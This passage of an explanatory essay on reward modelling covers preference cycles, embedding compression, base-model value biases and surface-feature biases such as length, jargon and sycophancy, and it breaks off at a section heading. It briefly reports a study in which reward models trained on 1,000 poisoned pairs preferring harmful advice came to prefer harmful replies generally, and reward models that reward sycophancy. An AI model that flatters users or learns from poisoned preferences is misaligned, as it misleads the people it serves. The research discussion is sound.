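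$$D\big(\tfrac23\,\big\|\,\tfrac12\big) = \ln 2 - \big(\tfrac23\ln\tfrac32 + \tfrac13\ln 3\big) \approx 0.057 \text{ nats}$$

for every pair of different replies.

An embedding could describe each reply with two bits, one for whether it answers the question and one for whether it is serious. The joke is (1,0), the refusal is (0,1) and the explanation is (1,1). This embedding separates all three replies, so it has no embedding loss, and the whole 0.057 is agreement cost.

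An embedding that keeps only the first bit merges the joke with the explanation. The refusal loses to one of them in two thirds of comparisons and beats the other in two thirds, so its average win rate against the merged pair is 1/2. Averaging hides the cycle, and equal scores fit the averages perfectly.

| Embedding | Embedding loss per pair | Agreement cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
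| First bit only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |

The loss has moved from one column to the other, but the total is unchanged because the excess loss of a given set of scores depends only on the true win rates and the predictions. The embedding that produced the scores affects only how the formula divides that loss.

Scores can also fail to fit preferences that contain no cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that A beats C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, the ranking is clear, but no scores reproduce all three win rates.

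### How often cycles occur

Any cycle among many outputs implies one among just three of them, as *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves, so researchers can search for cycles by checking triples. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, provided that three or more people rank them at random. The rankings may favour some responses over others. (Dong, Yu and Poupart describe this as a result about a growing number of annotators, but it concerns a growing number of responses.)

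Knowing that a cycle exists is little help in judging how much harm it does. If three annotators rank responses in random order, each triple has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thousands of responses will then almost certainly contain at least one cycle, even though most triples do not form one. Annotators who broadly agree produce fewer cycles.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, found cycles in real data on preferences, elections and online games. They also showed that a standard test can easily miss a model's failure to represent cycles. In their invented tournament, a model with one score per player gets two of eight match-ups wrong, yet its accuracy is only two percentage points lower than that of a model that can represent cycles.

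Majority preferences can form cycles even when each person's choices are consistent. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare AI-generated graphics in pairs and found no cycles within any one designer's choices for a prompt. The designers could keep choosing until their ranking settled, which may have removed some cycles. The team recommends checking every new preference dataset for majority cycles before training, which helps distinguish random answers from groups with incompatible tastes.

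Some developers try to remove cycles from their preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on preparing data for a family of reward models, attributes cycles to near-ties, subjective tasks and conflicts between groups of annotators. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights comparisons that create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. That makes sense for a near-tie between two good answers, but when the cycle comes from a conflict between groups, the correction changes someone's sincere judgment so that a single score can fit the data.

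Another solution is to stop insisting on a single score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each reply a score $r$ and a short vector $v$, and compute the log-odds that reply $i$ beats reply $j$ as

$$(r_i - r_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

where swapping the two replies reverses the sign of the added term. If the vectors for the joke, the refusal and the explanation point in directions 120 degrees apart, each reply can beat the next by exactly 2/3, and the excess loss disappears. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the method improved one small model by only 1.23%. Cycles may therefore matter little on that benchmark, although a benchmark that mostly has agreed answers is a poor place to look for them.

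Representing the cycle doesn't settle which reply the chatbot should give, because two thirds of annotators would prefer a different reply to whichever one it gives. A chatbot trained with Nash learning, described in the previous section, would give each reply a third of the time. It would tell the joke equally often whether the people who ranked it last mildly disliked it or found it intolerable.

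### Whether a smaller embedding can be better

Dong, Yu and Poupart argue that reward models face a trade-off, because a richer embedding discards fewer distinctions but exposes more cycles. They prove a lower bound on the excess loss for an embedding with $d$ dimensions:

$$L(r) - L^* \;\ge\; 2e_d + \frac{\ell_\delta^2}{2}\,\bar P_d^{\,\delta}, \qquad \ell_\delta = \ln\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

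Here $e_d$ is the average squared difference between the true win rates and the averages visible through the embedding. The margin $\delta$ sets which cycles count. With $\delta = 0.1$, every majority in the cycle must be at least 60%. $\bar P_d^{\,\delta}$ is the probability that three randomly drawn replies form such a cycle, with less weight on cycles that contain a very lopsided comparison. The loss is therefore at least a penalty for discarded distinctions plus a penalty for visible cycles. If each larger embedding keeps every distinction made by the smaller ones, $e_d$ cannot rise as $d$ grows. The team proves that a lower limit on the cycle term rises with $d$, and concludes that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be worse than one in between.

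A lower bound can be a poor guide to the actual loss. With $\delta = 1/6$, the bound for the three-reply example is 0.012 nats with both bits and 0.037 with one bit, which makes the richer embedding look better, but the actual loss is 0.038 in both cases. (These figures are averages over random draws that sometimes pair a reply with itself, so the loss is lower than 0.057.) The theorem also covers only scores whose predictions are no more lopsided than the win rates visible through the embedding, and the best-fitting scores can violate this condition.

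A more basic problem with the claimed trade-off is that a scorer on a richer embedding can always ignore the extra information and reproduce the scores it would have given with the smaller one. If training finds the best possible scores, adding distinctions therefore cannot raise the total excess loss. A richer embedding can do worse only for other reasons, such as too little data or incomplete training.

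This affects how to read the team's experiments. The synthetic data came from several types of simulated annotator whose preferences combined a shared ranking, a cyclic part that varied by type, and random variation. Each item had a binary code, and the team kept its first $d$ bits. They also used three real datasets:

- Jester contains people's ratings of jokes on a continuous scale, which the team converted to comparisons.
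- Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi.
- MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), it has 3,355 votes on comparisons among six models.

For the real data, a pretrained language model embedded the joke texts, the types of sushi or the chatbot answers. On all four datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size, though for MT-Bench the paper says only that it "may be" lowest there.

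On the synthetic data, each larger code kept all the bits of the smaller ones, so the best possible scores could not have produced a minimum at an intermediate size. The team fitted one score per group of indistinguishable items by gradient descent, with steps that shrank over time. A larger embedding has more groups, and the fit may have stopped before their scores were right. In the version for direct preference optimization (DPO), the team averaged a fixed chatbot's implicit scores within each group and didn't refit them. A small embedding averages over more items and smooths out the chatbot's errors, which would explain the minimum without any conflict among people. A moderate embedding may still be the practical choice because it is easier to fit with the limited data and time available in real training.

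Dong, Yu and Poupart also warn that training the embedding together with the scorer doesn't reliably find a good balance. In their model of repeated training, high-scoring replies become more common with each round. Neither part of the loss has to fall, and the process settles only when every reply has the same score. In a ten-round simulation, the total loss increased. The model omits the usual limit on how far a chatbot can move from its original version, so it probably overstates the instability of ordinary RLHF.

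These data are very different from judgments of harm. Zhu and colleagues use the Sushi rankings as a reference point for purely subjective taste. Jester records how much people liked a joke, but someone can find a joke unfunny without thinking it unacceptable, or laugh at one they think a chatbot should never tell. The experiments therefore show that the decomposition works on real preferences, but they don't estimate how large either loss would be when people object to outputs.

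### Yes/no objections cannot form a cycle

Objections should cause less trouble, because a cycle requires people to rank outputs and an objection is an absolute judgment. If a hundred people judge every output, each output can be scored by the share who object. These scores have an order, so they can't form a cycle.

The same holds if a developer turns the answers into comparisons. An annotator then favours A over B only if they accept A and object to B. Annotators who accept both or object to both cancel out, so A's lead over B is the number who accept A minus the number who accept B. A majority of those with a preference therefore always favours the output with fewer objections. Social choice theorists call such preferences dichotomous, and *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) lists them among the conditions under which majority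 rule gives a consistent ranking.

If a classifier learns the share of people who object to each output, disagreement between people doesn't have to cause any error, because one number per output can match every share exactly. But the classifier still can't recover distinctions that the embedding discards. If 60% of people object to a mocking joke and 10% object to an affectionate one, an embedding that merges the two makes the classifier give both the average, 35%. A threshold of 50% would then let both through. With enough data, keeping more information in the embedding can improve the classifier and won't make it worse.

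Converting the answers to comparisons and fitting a reward model would reintroduce some loss of agreement, even if the preferences contain no cycle. If 10%, 50% and 90% of people object to three outputs, respectively, and annotators without a preference choose at random, the first output beats the second 70% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. The first beats the third 90% of the time, but the Bradley-Terry formula implies 84% from the two 70% figures. Developers who already have yes/no judgments don't need to introduce this error.

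Yes/no answers avoid cycles by recording less information. In an example from *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014), 60% of voters approve of proposal A and 65% disapprove of proposal B, yet 75% prefer B to A. If every voter has a preference, then 35% must approve of both but prefer B, 25% approve only of A, and 40% disapprove of both but prefer B. The approval figures favour A because they omit the preferences of everyone who gave the two proposals the same answer.

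This may be acceptable for a filter, which is meant to block outputs that people reject rather than rank the ones they accept. But the 40% who disapprove of both may find B merely annoying and A intolerable. The soft label also doesn't show who objects, so if two jokes offend different people but have the same label, the classifier learns to score them the same even when the embedding separates them perfectly.

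### How few dimensions predict preferences

Embeddings typically contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a short list of features can predict a large part of people's recorded preferences. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues studied seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each comparison, they embedded both replies as lists of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features. It had 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical comparison.

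A language model described each feature, such as "uses emojis", after reading five pairs of replies that differed strongly on it. Another language model then used the description to judge 300 other pairs. The team kept the feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values. They estimated how much each remaining feature changed a reply's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the predicted win rate by 14 percentage points.

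Averaged over the datasets, the 32 features predicted people's choices with an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that the team trained on the full text. By the paper's calculation, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embedding's. These figures imply that the full embedding achieves about 80% of the reward model's improvement. Replacing the reward model with a simple scorer on a fixed embedding therefore loses roughly a fifth of that improvement, and reducing the embedding to 32 features loses a further 13% of it.

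Using more features, up to 128, left the average AUROC unchanged. On Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, 72 of the 128 features were distinct and well described, compared with 24 of 32. The additional features captured real differences between replies but didn't help predict which reply people chose.

Some preferences are missing from the data before anyone computes an embedding. Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, which concern features that differ between the replies on offer, from expressed preferences, which are visible in people's choices. Annotators for the Community Alignment and PRISM datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, the researchers asked one model for four replies with diverse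 values, so those replies differed more in content. If every reply in a dataset treats religion respectfully, annotators have no chance to object to mockery, so an embedding can't recover that judgment.

A feature can also record a preference without the context that explains it. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, even though three quarters of the annotators identified as politically centrist or left-wing. When the team read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. A reward model that learned a general penalty for the subject would also apply it when users asked about the environment.

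Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied principal component analysis to the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected replies in 550,000 comparisons. This method finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They used each direction as a separate scorer. For a small reward model with 2,048 dimensions, they tested the first 100 directions on benchmarks for qualities such as humour, reasoning and safety. Most of the directions that performed well came before the fortieth.

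They also combined directions to suit a particular quality, giving more weight to those that predicted five to fifteen example comparisons well. Accuracy with the small model rose from 73.3% to 81.4% on RewardBench and from 71.4% to 90.0% on a benchmark of more specific qualities. The gains levelled off at about 100 directions.

One hundred random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 78.7% and 84.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from fitting the weights to a few relevant examples rather than from finding the main dimensions of human preference.

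### What the remaining dimensions may contain

These short lists miss some of the signal, possibly for several reasons. A simple scorer can't use combinations of features that matter only together, and a reply's embedding may not show whether the reply is correct. The lists probably also leave out some unusual reasons for liking or disliking a reply. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and a language model matched 60.4% of these explanations to at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. Some of the unmatched explanations were probably too brief or vague to match any feature, but others may have given reasons that the list doesn't cover.

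Both methods are more likely to leave out rare objections than common ones, because they favour features that explain a lot of variation. Suppose one feature differs between the replies in half of all comparisons and another in one comparison out of a thousand. If both change the embedding by the same distance, the common feature contributes 500 times as much variance, so the rare one would have to move it about 22 times as far to rank equally high. A sparse autoencoder has a similar bias, since using one of its 32 features for something rare barely improves its average reconstruction. The example features that Movva and colleagues list for their datasets occur in 4% to 45% of comparisons.

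An embedding can omit a rare objection with little effect on standard accuracy measures. If an objection determines the choice in 0.5% of comparisons and a model guesses at random on them, learning the objection perfectly raises accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. So when accuracy stops improving at 32 features or 100 directions, what is left out may still include judgments that matter a great deal in the few cases where they apply.

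Relatively few comparisons can have a large effect on a reward model's safety. In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that people tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons in which this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other tasks hardly changed. They could find this feature because refusals appeared in 16% of comparisons. They might have missed an equally harmful pattern that appeared in one comparison out of a thousand.

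The safety results from Luo and colleagues also suggest that judgments of harm are not well captured by a few leading directions. With the small reward model, safety was the only specific quality on which none of the first 100 directions matched an ordinary trained scorer. In the adaptation tests, random directions did better on safety than the principal ones for both reward models, though not for an ordinary chatbot model. The weights for safety were spread fairly evenly across the 100 directions, whereas those for general chat were concentrated on the first few. The even spread could mean that harm has many separate components, but it may only mean that no direction stood out, because the weighting formula also gives nearly equal weights when all the directions predict about equally well.

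A rare objection can survive compression if it shares a direction with a common one. Mocking jokes about religion, for example, may resemble the rude or flippant replies that many people dislike. A reward model would then penalise these jokes without having learned anything about religion, and would probably penalise affectionate jokes too. An objection that resembles no common one, such as an objection to a respectful sentence that breaks a community's rule about naming the dead, can't survive this way. Luo and colleagues did not examine the last directions in their list and leave open whether these contain noise or "meaningful subtleties". Researchers could test this by adding a known rare objection to the training data and checking how many directions a scorer needs to detect it.

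## What the underlying language model adds

An embedding can add preferences as well as discard them, because developers build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and training it further on comparisons between replies. Those comparisons cover a tiny share of the replies the reward model will later score. For all other replies, the score depends on which of the judged replies the pretrained model represents as similar.

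Suppose two developers train reward models from different language models on the same comparisons, in which annotators preferred well-reasoned replies to practical questions. Each reward model learns a direction in its internal state that represents good reasoning. A user then asks what the greatest thing in the world is. In the first model, "freedom" happens to lie 0.6 along that direction and "love" 0.2, while in the second the values are reversed. The first model therefore predicts that 60% of people would choose "freedom", and the second predicts 40%. Both models fit the training data equally well, and no annotator compared the two words.

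Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that several different models fit the data equally well. Even models of the same design can differ in this way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) started from five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. After each was fine-tuned 20 times, reliance on stereotypes varied with the seed. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on new data. Two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 language models that differed only in their pretraining seeds, and found that those that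 never generalised fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that did. High accuracy on comparisons like those in the training set is therefore weak evidence about what determines a model's other scores.

### "Love" and "freedom"

Unlike the random differences between seeds, differences between families of language models can be systematic. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every token (a word or a fragment of one) in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2.

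Two models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" only slightly above "LOVE", at 3.36 compared with 3.25. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that 53% of people would choose "freedom". In the Gemma-based model, "freedom" was not among the 22 highest-scoring tokens, so the same formula predicts that at least two thirds would choose "LOVE".

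To measure such differences, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. The team tested six Llama-based and four Gemma-based reward models on 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. On these prompts they scored only the listed words rather than the whole vocabulary. (The paper gives the number of agency and communion words as 263, but its appendix describes a list of 162 nouns.)

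Given a prompt for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed with a prompt for the worst thing, as one would expect if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). If the ranks followed bell curves, a randomly drawn rank from the family that ranked a type of word higher would be above one from the other family about 61% of the time.

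This difference is relative, because even the Llama-based models put more communion words than agency words at the top. In a separate search of the tokens that all the models share, communion words took an average of 3.67 of the top ten places in Llama-based models, and agency words took 2.33. In Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0. The prompts are also close variants of one another, with "greatest" replaced by "best" or "ever" by "of all time". The result survives this rewording, but that is little evidence about the long replies that reward models normally score. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring replies of several tokens and found similar patterns, though in fewer tests.

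### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already be present in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues tested this by asking one small Llama model and one small Gemma model the same 54 questions and ranking 82 nouns by the probability each model gave them as the next word. Agency words again ranked higher for Llama and communion words for Gemma. The difference also appeared in the versions that Meta and Google had not yet trained to follow instructions, so instruction training can't be its only source.

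The second method treats the difference between two language models as if it were a reward model. When RLHF limits how far a chatbot may move from the original model, the ideal result multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Working backwards, if Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, then the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is $\log q - \log p$, apart from a scale and a constant. The trouble is that very rare words can dominate this measure. A word with a probability of one in a million in Llama and one in a billion in Gemma gets 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The team therefore weighted the difference by the average probability:

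$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

This reduces the rare word's score to about 0.000003. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered those words.

Among 85,517 shared tokens, the word with the highest score was "Freedom". "Love" had the lowest score apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, so the result is unlikely to depend on one unusual model. The gap generally grew with model size. Christian and colleagues don't explain how the values pass from the language model's probabilities to the reward model's scores, and leave that to future work.

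### How much preference data it takes

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the team also trained their own. They used identical settings and data for Llama and Gemma, saved each model every 1,000 steps, and scored the whole vocabulary on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. Training on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset narrowed the gap between the two models during the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, but the gap then stayed roughly constant and did not close. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

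Further runs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset. The gap shrank with more data, but the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the Nvidia dataset described earlier, is less than half that size.

Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and the gap between Qwen and Llama persisted even at 100,000 comparisons, the largest amount of data. A different team trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between those two as well. That team's method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, and it may have preserved the model's values too. All these base models date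 from 2024, so newer ones may not show the same preferences.

### How a surface feature replaces the reason for a choice

Some unwanted preferences come from the comparisons themselves. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that can make a reply look better than it is: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Longer replies may also be more thorough, so a simple correlation can't show whether a model rewards length or thoroughness. The team therefore built counterfactual pairs of replies that differ mainly in one feature.

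For the jargon pairs, GPT-4o rewrote a reply to add technical terms, then rewrote that version to remove them. Rewriting can change other things about a text, so the test compared the two rewritten versions with each other and not with the original. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves.

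On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained reward models and −0.12 with people's choices. Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. Both chose the version with more jargon less than half the time, but reward models did so in 47.5% of pairs and people in only 20.9%. Reward models chose sycophantic replies about as often as people did, roughly 50% of the time, while general-purpose language models acting as judges chose them about 75–85% of the time.

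Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preference for jargon in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train them. When only one reply contained jargon, annotators had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time, yet people rejected jargon in about four out of five of the edited pairs, where they saw it in isolation. A likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary replies often accompanies expertise, so annotators rewarded the expertise and the reward models learned to reward the jargon.

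The team also argues that reward models exaggerate patterns in the data. When only one reply used a list, annotators had chosen that reply 65.5% of the time, while the reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of the edited pairs. Part of this increase comes from counting only which reply scores higher. A model that gave every list a 65.5% chance of winning would score the list higher in every pair, and so would choose it 100% of the time. People who judged the edited pairs also chose lists about as often as the models did. The gaps for length and jargon are better evidence of a problem, but all four reward models learned from the same data, and the team didn't separate the contribution of their base models.

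A reward model trained on objections to abuse can learn in the same way to penalize mentions of the people abused. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues compared reward scores with rankings from a website where 12,515 visitors had voted on pairs of people, things and ideas. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd out of roughly 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked the phrase 6,591st on average. The website's users aren't representative of the public, but the gap is very large. The team suspects that the names of such groups appear unusually often in rejected replies. A reward model trained on objections to religious jokes could similarly learn to mark down any mention of the religion, though the sixteen believers in the running example didn't ask for that.

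A language model can also add preferences when it replaces the human annotator. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had Gemma choose between replies according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded it.

Developers can correct some of these preferences once they know about them. Bharadwaj and colleagues added up to 1,000 examples per feature in which the rejected reply had the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a standard benchmark hardly changed. But correcting for a feature that people sometimes want can cause other errors. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two ways of weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than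 doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply.

### What a labelled score measures

One way to look for unwanted preferences is to split the reward into named parts. ArmoRM, one of the ten models in the agency and communion study, scores 19 kinds of rating separately and combines the scores into one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built it by fitting a linear head for each kind of rating to an existing Llama-based reward model, which they left unchanged (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). A small network sets the weight of each head based on the user's prompt.

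No head is called "harmlessness", and the closest is "beavertails-is_safe", which learned from 30,000 records marked safe or unsafe. A head's name also doesn't fully show whose judgment it learned. About 200 people in the United States supplied the ratings for "helpsteer-helpfulness", but GPT-4 supplied those for "ultrafeedback-helpfulness" and "ultrafeedback-honesty". The honesty head therefore learned what GPT-4 rated as honest under a particular rubric, which may differ from what people would have judged honest.

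Even with ratings from people, a head may learn something that merely accompanies the quality in its name. If most of the safe replies in the training data are refusals, a head can predict the safety labels well by detecting refusals. It would then give a high score to a refusal that insults the user's religion and a low score to a respectful explanation of it. Wang and colleagues found a problem of this kind with length, because most of their heads correlated strongly with the head for verbosity. They corrected each score $r_i$ by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

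$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. On other data, the correlation may return.

Heads can be correlated even when the labels are right, though. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) points out that better answers tend to be better in several ways at once, so accurate scores for correctness and helpfulness should rise together.

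The combined score is harder to interpret than the names of its heads suggest. In *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, the page published with the model, Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The head with the largest weight is "code-complexity", although the question has nothing to do with code. Individual heads can still be accurate. Annotators had rated the reply to this user 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 on five qualities, and the heads predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. The example shows that an accurate head may contribute to a score for reasons its name doesn't explain, though one example can't show how often such odd weights occur.

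The weights also change from prompt to prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, uses ArmoRM as a stress test and warns that no single direction in ArmoRM's internal state can represent the final score. For overall analyses, the library averages the 19 directions, an approximation that ignores the changing weights. The newer *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the plain average of five heads that share one rubric, so each head always has a weight of one fifth. This makes the calculation transparent, but someone still has to check what each head measures.

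Ordinary preference data are a poor basis for such a check. If annotators chose a reply because it was clearer, a good safety head may not predict their choice. A fairer test would use pairs that differ in harm but match in length, tone and quality, and would include both harmful refusals and harmless answers.

### When pretrained knowledge helps

The same mechanism can produce sensible judgments about cases the data didn't cover. Suppose no annotator compared replies that name a dead person in a community whose customs forbid it. A language model trained on text about the custom may still represent such a reply as disrespectful, and a reward model built on it could then penalise the reply.

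There is good evidence that language models already contain much of what annotators would teach them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained a reward model only on labels that the language model had generated itself, chosen to be consistent with one another. The team then used this reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. This average is most informative where people largely agree. It doesn't show whether the method would handle a religious joke that divides them.

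Pretrained knowledge can spread bad preferences to new topics as readily as good ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial replies in which the "preferred" reply gave harmful advice. On general questions, the models then preferred harmful replies too. Control models trained on pairs of sound medical replies, with the politer one preferred, did not acquire a preference for harm. The pretrained models apparently represent harmful advice in different fields as similar, so a preference learned in one field spreads to others.

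Researchers can't tell whether a base model is filling gaps in the data helpfully or adding bias unless they know what people think about the cases the data leave out. Christian and colleagues showed that the choice of base model changes the scores. But they didn't ask people to choose between the agency and communion words, so their results can't show whether Llama or Gemma is closer to human opinion, or whether both are wrong.

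A better experiment would remove one subject, such as religion, from a preference dataset and use the rest to train reward models from several base models, with several random seeds for each. About a hundred people would then judge each new reply about religion, which is enough to estimate the percentage who object, give or take about ten points. The researchers would also need a separate sample of believers.

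| Scores from different base models | Match with people's judgments | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Close | Helpful filling-in |
| Similar | Poor | A bias that the base models or the remaining data share |
| Different | Close for some models only | Helpful filling-in by some base models and bias in others |
| Different | Poor for all | Each base model adds its own bias |

The second row shows why comparing base models isn't enough. Yang found that seven reward models tended to favour the opinions of the same demographic groups, which could be a case of shared bias. Tests on held-out categories of harm provide part of the comparison with people, but usually only for majority labels.

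To find out where a good match comes from, researchers could also score the same replies with reward models trained on randomly shuffled labels. If those models matched people's judgments too, the match would come from the base model alone. If only the properly trained models matched, pretrained knowledge would have helped them extend what they learned from annotators' judgments on other subjects. The researchers could then return the comparisons about religion to the training data a few hundred at a time. Scores that were right from the start should barely change, while a bias should shrink as comparisons are added. Developers could use the rate at which it shrinks to estimate how many new judgments to collect.

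## Representing each annotator instead of averaging them

A reward model trained on comparisons pooled across annotators gives a joke about a religious practice a single score. A developer can instead compress each annotator's judgments separately, predict whether each person will object to the joke, and combine the predictions later.

The per-annotator heads described earlier represent each annotator separately, but they only work for people who have already labelled many texts. Other methods represent individuals in a way that extends to new people, or use a few viewpoints to represent the whole population.

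| Form | What the developer keeps | What a new person has to provide | Can the person read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic labels | Age, gender, religion and similar facts | A short form | Yes |
| Learned vector | A list of numbers inferred from the person's judgments | Several judgments | No |
| Short text | A description of the person's values | Several judgments, or answers to a questionnaire | Yes |
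| Small set of reward functions | A few complete rankings, each with a share of the population | Nothing, or a choice among the functions | Only by choosing a different function |

### How much it helps to know who is judging

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) represents each annotator with a short description of their values, and compares this with using demographic labels or the annotator's past ratings. One language model, the encoder, takes some of a person's ratings and generates a list of values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, the decoder, uses the list to predict how that person will rate a new text. The team trained only the decoder, which helps keep the descriptions in ordinary language.

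To compare the forms, the team measured usable information, the drop in held-out loss when the model is told about the annotator:

$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average cross-entropy loss of a model that predicts the rating $Y$ from the text $X$ alone. $H(Y \mid X, R)$ is the loss of a second model that also uses $R$, a description of the annotator.

Suppose again that 16 of the 20 annotators who belong to the religion object to the joke, and four of the other 80 do. A model given only the text does best by predicting a 20% chance of objection for every annotator, which gives an average loss of 0.50 nats. If the model is also given each annotator's religion, it can predict 80% for members and 5% for the others, and the loss falls to 0.26. Religion therefore carries 0.24 nats of usable information about this joke, but it would carry none if 20% of each group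 objected.

Half the people in each dataset supplied ratings for training the decoder, and the other half were used only for testing, so the results are for annotators who weren't in the training data. The four large datasets cover answers to a US opinion survey (OpinionQA); judgments of hateful comments; the larger part of DICES, which has 990 conversations; and moral judgments of everyday actions (ValuePrism).

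| Dataset | Loss with the text only | Usable information in demographics | In the short text | In past ratings | Share of past ratings' information that the short text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 0.852 | not recorded | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

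Past ratings carried the most information on all four datasets. Demographics added almost nothing on hate speech and DICES, the two datasets about offensive or unsafe text, but on the opinion survey they were slightly more informative than the short texts. Most of that came from political questions. Ideology alone carried 0.091 nats, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 for sex. The survey counts ideology as a demographic, but it is closer to a summary of someone's opinions than to a fact such as age.

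### What the 70% is a percentage of

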